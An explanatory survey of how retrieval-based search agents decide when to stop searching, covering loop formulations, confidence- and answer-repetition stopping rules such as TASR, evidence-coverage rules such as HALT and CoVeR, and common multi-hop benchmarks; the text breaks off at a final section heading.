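# How search agents decide to stop, search again or re-examine evidence, and how they compress their history

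## How a language-model agent searches in a loop

A search agent is a language model that takes a question, queries a source of text such as a search engine or a copy of Wikipedia, reads the results, and queries again until it gives an answer. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, picks the query out of that text, runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. One pass through this cycle is a round. Commercial "deep research" tools and many experimental fact-checking systems work this way.

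An agent searches in a loop because one search often cannot find the answer. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search for those words finds the Wikipedia article about Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the article does not mention the country. The agent first has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then search for Mack Rides to find that the company is in Germany. The second query depends on the company's name, which is not in the question. Questions like this are called multi-hop questions, and each linked fact is a hop.

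An agent that can search repeatedly has to decide when to stop. If it answers before it has enough evidence (under-search), it is guessing, though it may guess correctly. If it keeps searching after it has enough (over-search), it wastes time and money and fills up its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

### The general form

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *WFM*, a paper on retrieval from linked documents, write the loop in a compact form that fits most search agents. With the letters slightly changed, it is:

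Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ ∪ Dₜ

(yₜ, qₜ₊₁, fₜ) = LLM(q, Eₜ)

Here q is the user's question and Dₜ is the set of passages retrieved in round t. The first search uses q as its query. Eₜ is all the evidence retrieved through round t, since each round adds passages without replacing earlier ones. The model uses q and Eₜ to produce a candidate answer yₜ, a follow-up query qₜ₊₁ aimed at whatever seems to be missing, and a flag fₜ that is either Continue or Final. The loop ends as soon as the flag is Final. If that never happens, the loop ends after round B, where B is the round budget, and the harness returns the last candidate answer.

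A single call to the model produces all three outputs, so the same model writes the answer and judges whether the evidence for it is sufficient. The formula includes no check that the flag is correct, so Final means only that the model wrote "Final". If the budget runs out first, the user gets an answer that the model had just marked as unfinished.

Many agents don't write candidate answers. In each round, the model writes either a search query or a final answer, and the search stops when it answers.

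### Stop, search again or look back

The flag lets an agent stop or search again, but the agent can also re-examine the evidence it has. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) shows a run in which the question asks for the American actor, born on February 15, 1914, who stars in *An Annapolis Story*. The agent first guesses Kevin McCarthy, correctly, and searches for his date of birth. The search returns a politician of the same name, born in 1965. The agent accepts that date and answers "Not Found".

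Instead of stopping, the agent could have searched again with the word "actor" in the query, which brings up the right man in the corrected version of the run. It could also have re-examined the result it already had and noticed that the text describes a politician, which would have required no further search.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which many later search agents build on, gave a language model three commands for using Wikipedia, one each for searching, re-examining evidence and stopping. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page. "Lookup" finds the next sentence containing a given string in the open page, like Ctrl+F in a browser. "Finish" submits an answer. Lookup is a limited kind of re-examination because it returns the agent to a source it has already found but can show it parts of the page it has not yet seen.

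Before the model chooses anything, the harness has settled how much of the past it gets to read. Some notation helps here. Wen and colleagues record a run as a sequence of thoughts τ, actions a and observations o, where an observation is whatever the tool sends back. The history after round t is then

Hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

The visible context Vₜ is the text that the harness passes to the model for its next decision:

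Vₜ = g(Hₜ), and the model produces τₜ₊₁ and aₜ₊₁ from Vₜ.

The function g stands for everything the harness does to the record before the model sees it. In the simplest case, which Wen and colleagues assume, g changes nothing, so Vₜ = Hₜ. Once the history outgrows the context window, g has to drop or shorten part of it, for example by compaction, which replaces history with a summary.

Distinguishing Hₜ from Vₜ helps diagnose failed runs, because two different failures can look from the outside as if the agent ignored its evidence. In one, the deciding fact is in Vₜ but the model misjudges it. In the other, the agent found the fact in an earlier round, so it is in Hₜ, but the harness has since removed it from Vₜ.

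### Where the loop came from

The early designs left the model unchanged and put the whole procedure into the prompt. Self-Ask (2022), as Khot and colleagues describe it, prompts a model to break a question into subquestions and answers each with a call to Google Search. In IRCoT, Khot and colleagues' own method, the model writes one sentence of reasoning, and the harness uses it as the next query and adds the retrieved paragraphs to the prompt for the next sentence. The process stops when a sentence contains "answer is:" or after eight steps. The harness keeps at most 15 paragraphs because the prompt also has to hold worked examples, so even this early loop limited the visible context.

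On four test sets, IRCoT with GPT-3 found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. Answers improved by 7 to 13 points on three of the sets. On the fourth, answers did not improve even though retrieval improved by 21 points, probably because GPT-3 already knew much of the material.

Yao and colleagues had more mixed results with ReAct. On two-hop questions, their agent gave the exact reference answer 27.4% of the time, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning step by step without search. It did better than the model without search at checking claims, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. Their best result on the questions, 35.1%, came from a hybrid in which the harness stopped the search if the agent had not answered within seven rounds, and instead took the majority answer from 21 that the model had reasoned out without searching. They found that more rounds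 did not help, as only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer had used all seven. After reading a sample of failed runs by hand, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

The reason ReAct works on some tasks is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its gains in planning tasks to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the test problems, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions does not explain them. The evidence comes from tasks such as AlfWorld, a household text game, so it is unclear how far it applies to search.

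*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory across attempts. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the last one to three notes. The paper reports a gain of 20 percentage points on multi-hop questions. However, the experiment identified failed attempts by comparing their answers with the reference answer, and the agent kept trying until it was right or had failed three times in a row on the same question. An agent in ordinary use has no reference answer, so the result shows how much reflection can help when failures are reliably detected, but leaves open how to detect them in ordinary use.

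In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to judge its own retrieval and output by writing special markers along with its text. One marker indicates whether to retrieve anything before the next sentence. The others record whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all, and how useful the response is on a scale from one to five. Because the model assigns each marker a probability, an operator can set a threshold to make it retrieve more or less often. The researchers trained a smaller critic on GPT-4's judgements and used it to label the final model's training text, so the model's standard for what counts as supported comes from GPT-4.

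From 2025 on, reinforcement learning took over part of the job that prompts had done. In this kind of training a model tries many runs and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, let the model mix reasoning and queries freely, up to a budget of B actions, and rewarded it only for the final answer:

reward = EM(predicted answer, reference answer),

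which is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they do not. They excluded the retrieved text from the training objective, so that the model learned to search and reason and did not learn to imitate search results. Averaged over seven question sets, it beat the retrieval baselines by 41% in relative terms with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 20% with a 3-billion one. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month, also trains the model by reinforcement learning with no worked reasoning to imitate.

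That reward includes no term for stopping. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the run used one search or the whole budget, and whether the answer was a lucky guess or had good evidence behind it. The model still learns when to stop, but only indirectly, through being rewarded for correct answers.

### How one agent decides to finish

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, describe a search agent for questions about images, and they spell out its exits in unusual detail. In each round the model returns its reasoning, its next action, a field named "should_stop" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The loop ends under any of four conditions:

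- the model sets "should_stop" to true with a confidence above 0.7;
- two tool calls in a row fail;
- the estimated length of the context exceeds a limit, by default 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one);
- the agent has completed six rounds.

Only the first of these conditions concerns the answer. The other three concern broken tools, a full context window and an exhausted budget, and after any of them the harness still prompts the model for a concise final answer. The first condition relies on the model's self-reported confidence, which is an unreliable guide to correctness. It is also unclear what the confidence score refers to, because in the sample reply that Peng and colleagues print, a score of 0.8 accompanies a decision to continue.

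When the estimate exceeds the context limit, the harness deletes the most recent round and goes straight to the final answer. If that round found the missing fact, the fact stays in Hₜ but is removed from Vₜ, so the model has to answer without seeing it.

These other exits are common. Before training, 32% of runs stopped after one round and another 30% after two. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 2.27 rounds to 4.28, and the largest group of runs, 32%, reached the six-round limit. Some of those may have been ready to finish in round six anyway, so the limit ended at most 32% of runs. Accuracy rose along with search length. The larger of the two models that Peng and colleagues trained went from 40.9% to 54.6% correct on average across six test sets, but training also changed which tools it used, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra rounds alone.

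### Measures and test sets

Researchers mostly evaluate search agents by comparing their short answers with a reference. Exact match is the share of answers that equal the reference once spelling and punctuation are normalised. It can reject right answers, which made up 29% of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues sampled. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Mack Rides", the answer "Mack Rides GmbH" has P = 2/3 and R = 1, so it scores 0.8 on F1 and zero on exact match. When recall describes the search rather than the answer, it is the share of the needed passages that the agent found. Some newer work, including MTA-Agent, uses another language model to judge whether the answer means the same as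 the reference.

The test sets that recur most often are these:

- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, which crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of asking when Radiohead's singer was born, where the reader must first identify Thom Yorke. The data also mark the sentences that support each answer.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated them from templates, using Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata.
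- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built it because many HotpotQA questions allow a shortcut to the last hop, which lets an agent that stops early look better than it is. They filtered out questions where a strong model could answer a later hop without the earlier answer. A second version adds questions that the supplied text cannot answer.
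- BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web and easy to check, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).
- *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) moves a subset of these questions off the live web, whose changes make runs hard to compare. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes its fixed collection, which mixes supporting documents that people have verified with misleading near-misses. It is hard going for small models: in *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% exact match before training and 7.7% after it.
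- FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. The third label is awkward for a search agent, because no single passage can establish it.
- AVeriTeC does something similar with real claims that fact-checking organisations have examined, and uses evidence from the open web. It has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.
- AppWorld is the odd one out. It tests coding agents in a simulated world of apps and people, where the agent has to carry out a task and not just find a fact.

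## Stopping when the answer stops changing

The simplest stopping rules for a search agent use only what the model writes in each round, not the evidence it retrieves, and end the search once its answer seems settled. Stopping earlier could avoid unnecessary searches. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) ran 200 questions through Search-R1, the agent that Jin and colleagues trained, and found that 27.3% of its searches came when the retrieved text was already enough for a model to give the right answer.

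These rules use four main signals:

- A repeated answer. The harness asks for an answer in every round and compares it with the previous one.
- The logit margin. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The margin is the log-probability of the likeliest first token of the answer minus that of the runner-up, so a large margin means a strong preference.
- Stated confidence. The prompt asks the model to rate its own answer, for example from 1 to 5.
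- Similarity between drafts. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a second model turns each draft into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the harness measures how far apart successive embeddings are.

None of these signals measures whether the answer is right, so they help only to the extent that settled or confident answers tend to be right.

### Token confidence as a trigger for searching

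Researchers first used token probabilities to decide when to start a search. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, in which the model drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the harness keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it runs a search and has the model rewrite the sentence with the results in its context. The query is either the draft with the low-probability words removed or a question about those words. Searching for the unchanged draft may return misleading pages if the draft contains an error, such as the false claim that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania.

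Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argued that uncertainty about a token matters only if the token carries meaning and later text depends on it. They score each token as

S = H · a · s,

where H is the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens), a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives this one, and s is 0 for words like "the" and 1 for the rest. A score above a threshold triggers a search. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DRAGIN got 31.4% exact match on HotpotQA. Their own implementation of FLARE got 18.0%, which was worse than the 26.3% from a single search at the start. DRAGIN has timing problems too. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) shows cases where it searches only after the model has written a wrong word, and proposes watching the trend in uncertainty instead.

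### TASR step by step

Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, use token confidence to end a search. Their Training-Free Adaptive Stopping Rule works like this:

1. A retriever ranks passages against the question once. In round r the model sees the top r passages, so each round adds one.
2. The model writes a short answer after the word "Answer:", and the harness records the margin at the first token of that answer.
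3. The harness normalises the answer by removing capitals, articles, punctuation and extra spaces.
4. A calibrator converts the margin into an estimated chance that the answer is an exact match.
5. The search stops if the answer repeats the previous one and the estimated chance exceeds 0.25. If this never happens, the harness returns the answer from round five.

As a formula, with ãᵣ for the normalised answer in round r and mᵣ for the calibrated chance:

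stopᵣ = 1 if ãᵣ = ãᵣ₋₁ and mᵣ > 0.25, and 0 otherwise.

The first round has no earlier answer to repeat, so every question costs at least two calls to the model.

The calibration is necessary because the same raw margin can correspond to different accuracy on different models. Gemma-4-31B was the least accurate of the three models in the main experiment, yet its margins on open-domain questions averaged 9.50, about twice those of the other two. Kieback and colleagues ran each model on 100 questions with known answers and fitted a curve that maps the margin to the share of answers that were right. They used isotonic regression, which assumes only that the curve never falls as the margin rises.

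For example, suppose five answers, in order of increasing margin, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, which gives scores of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second score is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. A new answer with a margin between the second and third then has an estimated 50% chance of being right. After calibration, Gemma's average fell to 0.42, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for the other models.

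Each round has its own curve, because the same level of confidence means more once the model has read more. The rule is "training-free" in that it doesn't require training a stopping policy on past runs, but it does need those 100 labelled questions.

Kieback and colleagues trace one run in full. The agent has to find the title of a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play in which the poet who wrote "Whale Nation" had a main role.

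| Round | Passage added | Answer | Calibrated chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heathcote Williams (the poet) | Titus Andronicus | 0.30 | Continue, no earlier answer |
| 2 | The Tempest (1979 film) | The Tempest | 0.81 | Continue, answer changed |
| 3 | Next in the ranking | The Tempest | 0.80 | Stop |

A rule that used only the margin, with the same threshold, would have stopped in round 1 on a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have made it stop in round 2 with the right answer, saving a call. The example shows why the lower threshold needs a second check, but it doesn't show that the margin is useless on its own.

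A threshold of 0.25 accepts answers with an estimated chance of being right as low as 25%, so the decision to stop depends mostly on repetition. Kieback and colleagues estimate that repetition alone stops too early on a wrong answer in about 3% of runs, and that the margin check prevents about half of those early stops.

### What the rule gained

The main experiment used three open-weight models of 24 to 31 billion parameters, with 300 test questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Every question came with ten passages, two of which contained the needed facts. These are the averages:

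| Rule | F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always one passage | 35.29 | 1 |
| Always three passages | 53.98 | 3 |
| TASR | 57.40 | 3.13 |
| Always five passages | 60.52 | 5 |
| Stop at the first right answer (needs the answer key) | 65.26 | 1.61 |

With 0.13 extra calls, TASR gained about half of what two extra calls would have gained. The last row shows how much improvement is still possible. The result in that row is better than reading five passages every time, because additional passages sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

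Compared with three fixed calls, F1 rose by 8.59 points with Gemma but only 1.46 with Qwen and 0.23 with Devstral. Gemma's answers changed more often, so it also read more passages than the other models under the stopping rule. The amount of reading therefore matched that of three fixed calls on average across the models, but not for Gemma, and the experiment did not test four fixed calls as a comparison.

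Kieback and colleagues chose the rule by comparing 381 candidates on one model and one test set. The candidates used signals such as the overlap between passages, whether the answer appears in the evidence, and another model's judgment of whether the evidence supports the answer. Most candidates stopped the search as soon as any one of several signals fired. This was usually too early, because each signal fired in about half of all rounds, so at least one of a pair fired in about three quarters. Scoring passages for relevance worked especially badly. It stopped the search in round 1 on nearly every question, since a passage can be on topic without containing the answer.

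Kieback and colleagues acknowledge that one of 381 candidates may look good by luck. The better test is how the rule did on 31 other combinations of model, test set and retriever, with its threshold unchanged. Compared with always making three calls, TASR was significantly better in six of these, five of them with Gemma, and significantly worse in none. For most models, then, the rule saves a fraction of a call at about the same accuracy.

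Eight of those combinations used Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, which is roughly 20 times larger than the other models. TASR significantly outperformed three fixed calls in one of the eight and tied in the other seven. On three open-domain test sets with keyword search, it also tied with five fixed calls while making 44% to 51% fewer calls. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, stopping early lowered the score from 60.80 with five calls to 53.90.

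### Why stated confidence failed, and where it works

Kieback and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. Calibration can't fix this because it maps every 5 to the same estimated chance of being right, about 0.57, so any threshold accepts either nearly all answers or nearly none. The margin still varied, averaging 6.71 for right answers and 3.96 for wrong ones on Qwen. Kieback and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes these near-uniform ratings. In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), a model grading other models' answers gave the maximum confidence in all 14,400 judgements. Most of these were easy comparisons of a name or a number, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

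However, the choice of signals in TASR depends partly on how its prompt is written. When the model had to state its confidence before its answer, the share of 5s fell to 62.7%. A rule using calibrated stated confidence then beat three fixed calls by 5.84 F1 points, and answer repetition no longer helped. But F1 after five rounds also dropped, from 69.4 to 63.8.

On longer tasks, stated confidence was the best signal available. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of BrowseComp and two other hard test sets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the final step, AUROC for stated confidence averaged 0.85, and stated confidence beat every token-probability measure they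 tried in all 15 combinations of model and test set. They didn't try the margin at the first answer token.

Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. Confidence scores can rank runs well and still be badly inflated, so a fixed cut-off like MTA-Agent's 0.7 is risky without calibration.

Halfway through a run, no signal predicted the final result with an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which they detected in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs. They advise letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting it. These results don't contradict TASR, because they concern whether confidence midway predicts the final result, whereas a stopping rule requires an estimate of whether the current answer is right.

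Stated confidence and token probability may also measure partly different things. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and that each added information about when a model would decline to answer.

### When a stable answer is wrong

The best evidence against relying on repetition comes from tests on math problems. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted models' reasoning at many points and asked for the current answer each time. On one test set, accuracy was 50.5% when they stopped at the first three matching answers and 90.7% when the same runs continued to the end. They tried 3,520 versions of the rule, some requiring 30 matching answers. Of those that lost at most one percentage point of accuracy, the best saved 0.2% of the tokens. A rule based on the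 model's token confidence in a trial answer saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points.

Many of the early answers were placeholders that the model gave because it had to answer. In the first tenth of a run, rewording the request changed the answer 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. Stopping on such answers mostly does harm. A version that required 12 matching answers stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have dropped. In 155 of these cases, the answer was wrong and the full run would have ended with the right one, while in 16 the answer was right and the full run would have ended with a wrong one.

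It is unclear how much of this carries over to search. In the maths runs, the model has only its own new reasoning to go on between one answer and the next. In TASR it also reads a new passage. If that passage is relevant to the question, repeating the answer after reading it is some evidence that the answer is right. But eight of the ten passages in the main experiment were distractors, and repeating an answer after reading an irrelevant passage is weak evidence.

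Whether it is safe to stop early also depends on the type of question. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) stopped the model QwQ-32B once it repeated its answer. On factual questions, this cut token use by 45% and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0%, but on a set of maths problems accuracy fell from 98% to 59%. I expect stopping early to be less safe on questions with several hops than on simple factual ones, since a missing link can leave the model repeating a plausible guess.

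One remedy is to also check the reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) test for a stable, confident answer only after successive reasoning steps start to repeat each other in meaning. Across five models and five test sets, this removed 26.2% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) recommends stopping a settled run early only after a separate verifier has checked the answer.

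### Where TASR's rule applies

TASR never reformulates its query. Each round reveals the next passage in a fixed ranking, so the rule only determines how many passages to read. It would work poorly on the Lost Gravity question, which needs a second query. An agent that writes new queries could also repeat its answer just because its last query found nothing. Kieback and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

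The rule also depends on answers being short. The margin covers only the answer's first token, which in the example above was presumably "The" and so doesn't distinguish *The Tempest* from *The Winter's Tale*. In a small pilot, measures that covered every token of the answer tracked correctness better, but using them in the rule changed F1 by at most 0.22 points. In a long answer, the first token is an even weaker sign of whether the rest is right.

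Finally, the harness needs log-probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who had turned reasoning off got log-probabilities for ordinary text, but an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. Without log-probabilities, an operator can still compare answers or ask for a confidence rating, but loses the signal that worked best in TASR's standard prompt.

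### Stopping when drafts stop changing

For longer answers, Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares drafts by meaning. One model writes a draft from a fixed set of passages, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. The distance between successive drafts is

dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

where eₜ is the embedding of draft t. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a distance near 0 means that the drafts have nearly the same meaning. The loop stops after two distances in a row below 0.06. When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, and the loop stopped at round four. The last revision had lengthened the draft from 110 words to 162 with almost no change in meaning.

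On 60 HotpotQA questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than six fixed rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed limit of three rounds used 53% fewer, also with no detectable loss. Returning the first draft used 86% fewer and had the highest average quality of any practical rule. The rule saved tokens by running fewer rounds, so monitoring the drafts had no benefit over setting a lower limit. HotpotQA answers are short, so revision had little to improve, and the quality scores came from a small model whose judgements were noisy.

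Shrivastava also tested a version that scored every draft's quality and stopped when the score no longer rose. It stopped sooner, after 2.4 rounds on average, but the scoring took so many tokens that the total was 129% higher than for running all six rounds. Picking the best-scoring draft from each run in hindsight would have raised quality by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the distance between drafts nor the change in score could identify that draft during the run.

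## Stopping when the evidence covers every part of the question

A model can settle on an answer before it has found the facts the answer depends on. Some stopping rules therefore end the search once the retrieved text covers everything the question requires, regardless of how settled the answer is.

### What counts as enough evidence

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a text C as sufficient for a question Q if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a harness can apply it during a search. For the same reason, a text containing a false statement can be sufficient.

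The text has to supply the connections between facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to tell where Bob was born. It becomes enough if the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a second sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille shows that he lives in France.

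Given one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether a text was sufficient to answer a question on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But models often answer correctly without sufficient evidence or incorrectly despite having it. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by luck, as on yes/no questions. When the text was sufficient, the models still gave some wrong answers, sometimes because they failed to combine its facts.

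Joren and colleagues used the label mainly to decide when a model should decline to answer. An agent could also use it to decide when to stop searching, but a single label for the whole text doesn't show which fact is missing. A text that mentions every person in the question can also look complete even when it lacks a necessary date.

### HALT step by step

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, check each hop separately:

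1. Before the search, a model reads the question and writes one claim for each hop. The claim describes what the evidence must establish and names the page or entity that should provide it.
2. After each round, a second model, the verifier, compares every claim with every newly retrieved sentence. It labels each pair MATCH, PARTIAL or NULL.
3. For each claim, the harness keeps the best label so far.
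4. The search stops when every claim has a MATCH. Otherwise it continues until the agent stops by itself or runs out of rounds.

If Sₜ is the set of new sentences in round t and V(cₖ, s) is the verifier's label for claim k and sentence s, then the running label is

Lₖ(t) = max{ Lₖ(t−1), V(cₖ, s) for all s in Sₜ }, where NULL < PARTIAL < MATCH,

and the search stops at the first t for which Lₖ(t) = MATCH for every k.

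The verifier is a 3-billion-parameter model that Roh and Han trained on HotpotQA's annotations. They labelled a pair of claim and sentence MATCH if the sentence was the annotated support for the claim, PARTIAL if it was another sentence from the same page, and NULL if it came from a distractor page. A PARTIAL label doesn't count towards stopping.

The Lost Gravity question needs two claims, one giving the roller coaster's manufacturer and one giving the manufacturer's country. An invented run might go like this:

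| Round | New sentence | Manufacturer | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost Gravity is a roller coaster at Walibi Holland. | PARTIAL | NULL | Continue |
| 2 | Mack Rides built Lost Gravity. | MATCH | NULL | Continue |
| 3 | Mack Rides also makes water rides. | MATCH (kept) | PARTIAL | Continue |
| 4 | Mack Rides is a German company. | MATCH (kept) | MATCH | Stop |

After round 1, a model might answer "the Netherlands" based only on the park's name, then give the same answer in round 2. A rule that stops when an answer repeats could end the search there, but HALT would continue because nothing yet supports the second claim. In round 3, the new sentence doesn't mention Lost Gravity, but the first claim keeps its earlier label, so the verifier doesn't need to reread old sentences.

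Requiring every claim to match makes a large difference. A version that stopped at the first matched claim ended the search in round 1 on 77% of HotpotQA questions.

### What HALT saved

Roh and Han tested HALT on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The agents used the Self-Ask method with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and could run for up to eight rounds. *CoVeR*, a follow-up paper (Roh and Han, 2026), reports that the original 3B runs never went beyond six. The agents searched only the paragraphs that came with each question, so the evidence was always available. A separate 3B model wrote the final answer from the retrieved sentences, so that all stopping rules were scored the same way.

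In one condition, the claims came from the benchmark's own annotations of the supporting facts. A real user has no such annotations, so this condition shows what HALT could save with a nearly perfect list. In the other, a 3B model wrote the claims from the question alone. These are the changes in the number of rounds, compared with letting the agent run:

| Agent and claims | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
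|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, annotated claims | −45% | −37% | −20% |
| 3B, generated claims | −18% | −17% | −2% |
| 7B, annotated claims | −9% | −6% | −7% |

The 7B agent stopped by itself on nearly every question, so there was little to cut. The 3B agent used its whole budget on 78% to 88% of the questions.

Exact match changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in each of the nine cases. Roh and Han also ran a non-inferiority test to check whether the data ruled out a loss of more than two points. They did in every case except the 3B agent on HotpotQA with annotated claims. There, exact match fell from 30.6% to 29.7%, and the confidence interval extended to a loss of 2.6 points, so a loss of more than two points is possible but not established.

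Stopping every run after three rounds works almost as well as HALT on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, HALT with annotated claims scored 29.7% after an average of 3.15 rounds, and the three-round limit scored 29.4%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, HALT with generated claims scored 18.5% after 4.56 rounds, and the limit scored 18.4%. On MuSiQue, HALT scored 7.5% against 6.6% for the limit, but it took 5.40 rounds. So with generated claims, HALT's main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to find the right limit for each kind of question.

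On 100 HotpotQA questions, HALT with generated claims cut the average time from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds, but the verifier processed more tokens than the shorter searches saved.

CoVeR reduces that cost by skipping checks that are almost certain to fail. It compares embeddings of the claims and the retrieved sentences and computes

m = maxₖ (1 − the highest cosine similarity between claim k and any sentence).

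If m is above 0.16, at least one claim has nothing similar to it in the evidence, so the agent searches again without calling the verifier. For example, one question asks which film's director died earlier, *Remember the Day* or *Cast Up by the Sea*. For two rounds m stayed at 0.18 because nothing in the evidence linked the second film to a director. In the third round m fell to 0.13, so the agent called the verifier for the first time, and the verifier ended the search. Skipping the verifier when m is above 0.16 removed 62% of verifier calls on HotpotQA and 68% on 2WikiMultihopQA, with almost no change in exact match.

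However, similarity can't replace the verifier, because a sentence can resemble a claim without supporting it. When Roh and Han tuned a similarity-only rule to be as safe as the verifier, the rule never stopped a search.

### Searching all of Wikipedia

In a pilot, Roh and Han let the 3B agent search all of Wikipedia instead of a few supplied paragraphs. Its exact match on HotpotQA fell to 10.9%. Even with annotated claims, HALT stopped only 6.4% of the runs, down from 67.6%. It saved 4% of the rounds with no loss of accuracy. On Bamboogle, another set of multi-hop questions, HALT used generated claims and stopped 3 of 125 runs.

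A rule that seldom stops a search saves little, but it can still help identify answers that are more likely to be right. In the 64 HotpotQA runs that HALT stopped, 39.1% of the answers were right, compared with 9.2% in the other runs. Most of that difference comes from which questions met the stopping rule, since the same 64 runs scored 35.9% when they continued to the end. An operator could use full coverage as a sign that an answer deserves more trust, at least if the claims are good, but the HotpotQA pilot didn't test generated claims.

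### Forcing an agent to continue

The same check can also detect under-search. The 7B agent stopped before every annotated claim had a match on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. For the 511 HotpotQA questions in this group, Roh and Han made the agent keep searching until every claim had a match or it had used eight rounds. Exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

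This is good evidence that the agent had been stopping too early, when it could still have found useful evidence. In 57% of the forced runs, it found matching evidence for every claim. Exact match rose by 26.2 points in those runs, compared with 2.7 points in the rest. Some of that gap may arise because questions with easily found evidence are also easier to answer.

The coverage check was useful mainly for choosing which runs to extend, and the experiment provides less evidence about when to stop. Running the same questions for the full eight rounds gave 31.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from searching more and only about one point from stopping at coverage. The results with generated claims also suggest this. Only 114 of the 511 runs reached coverage with those claims, yet exact match over the whole HotpotQA sample rose by 7.1 points, close to the 8.2 points with annotated claims.

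The scores also come from the separate 3B model, which read only the retrieved sentences, so they show that the evidence improved. The 7B agent's own answers may have improved less, because it could have known some answers from memory.

Other agents also under-search. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench study, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

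### Asking why something is missing

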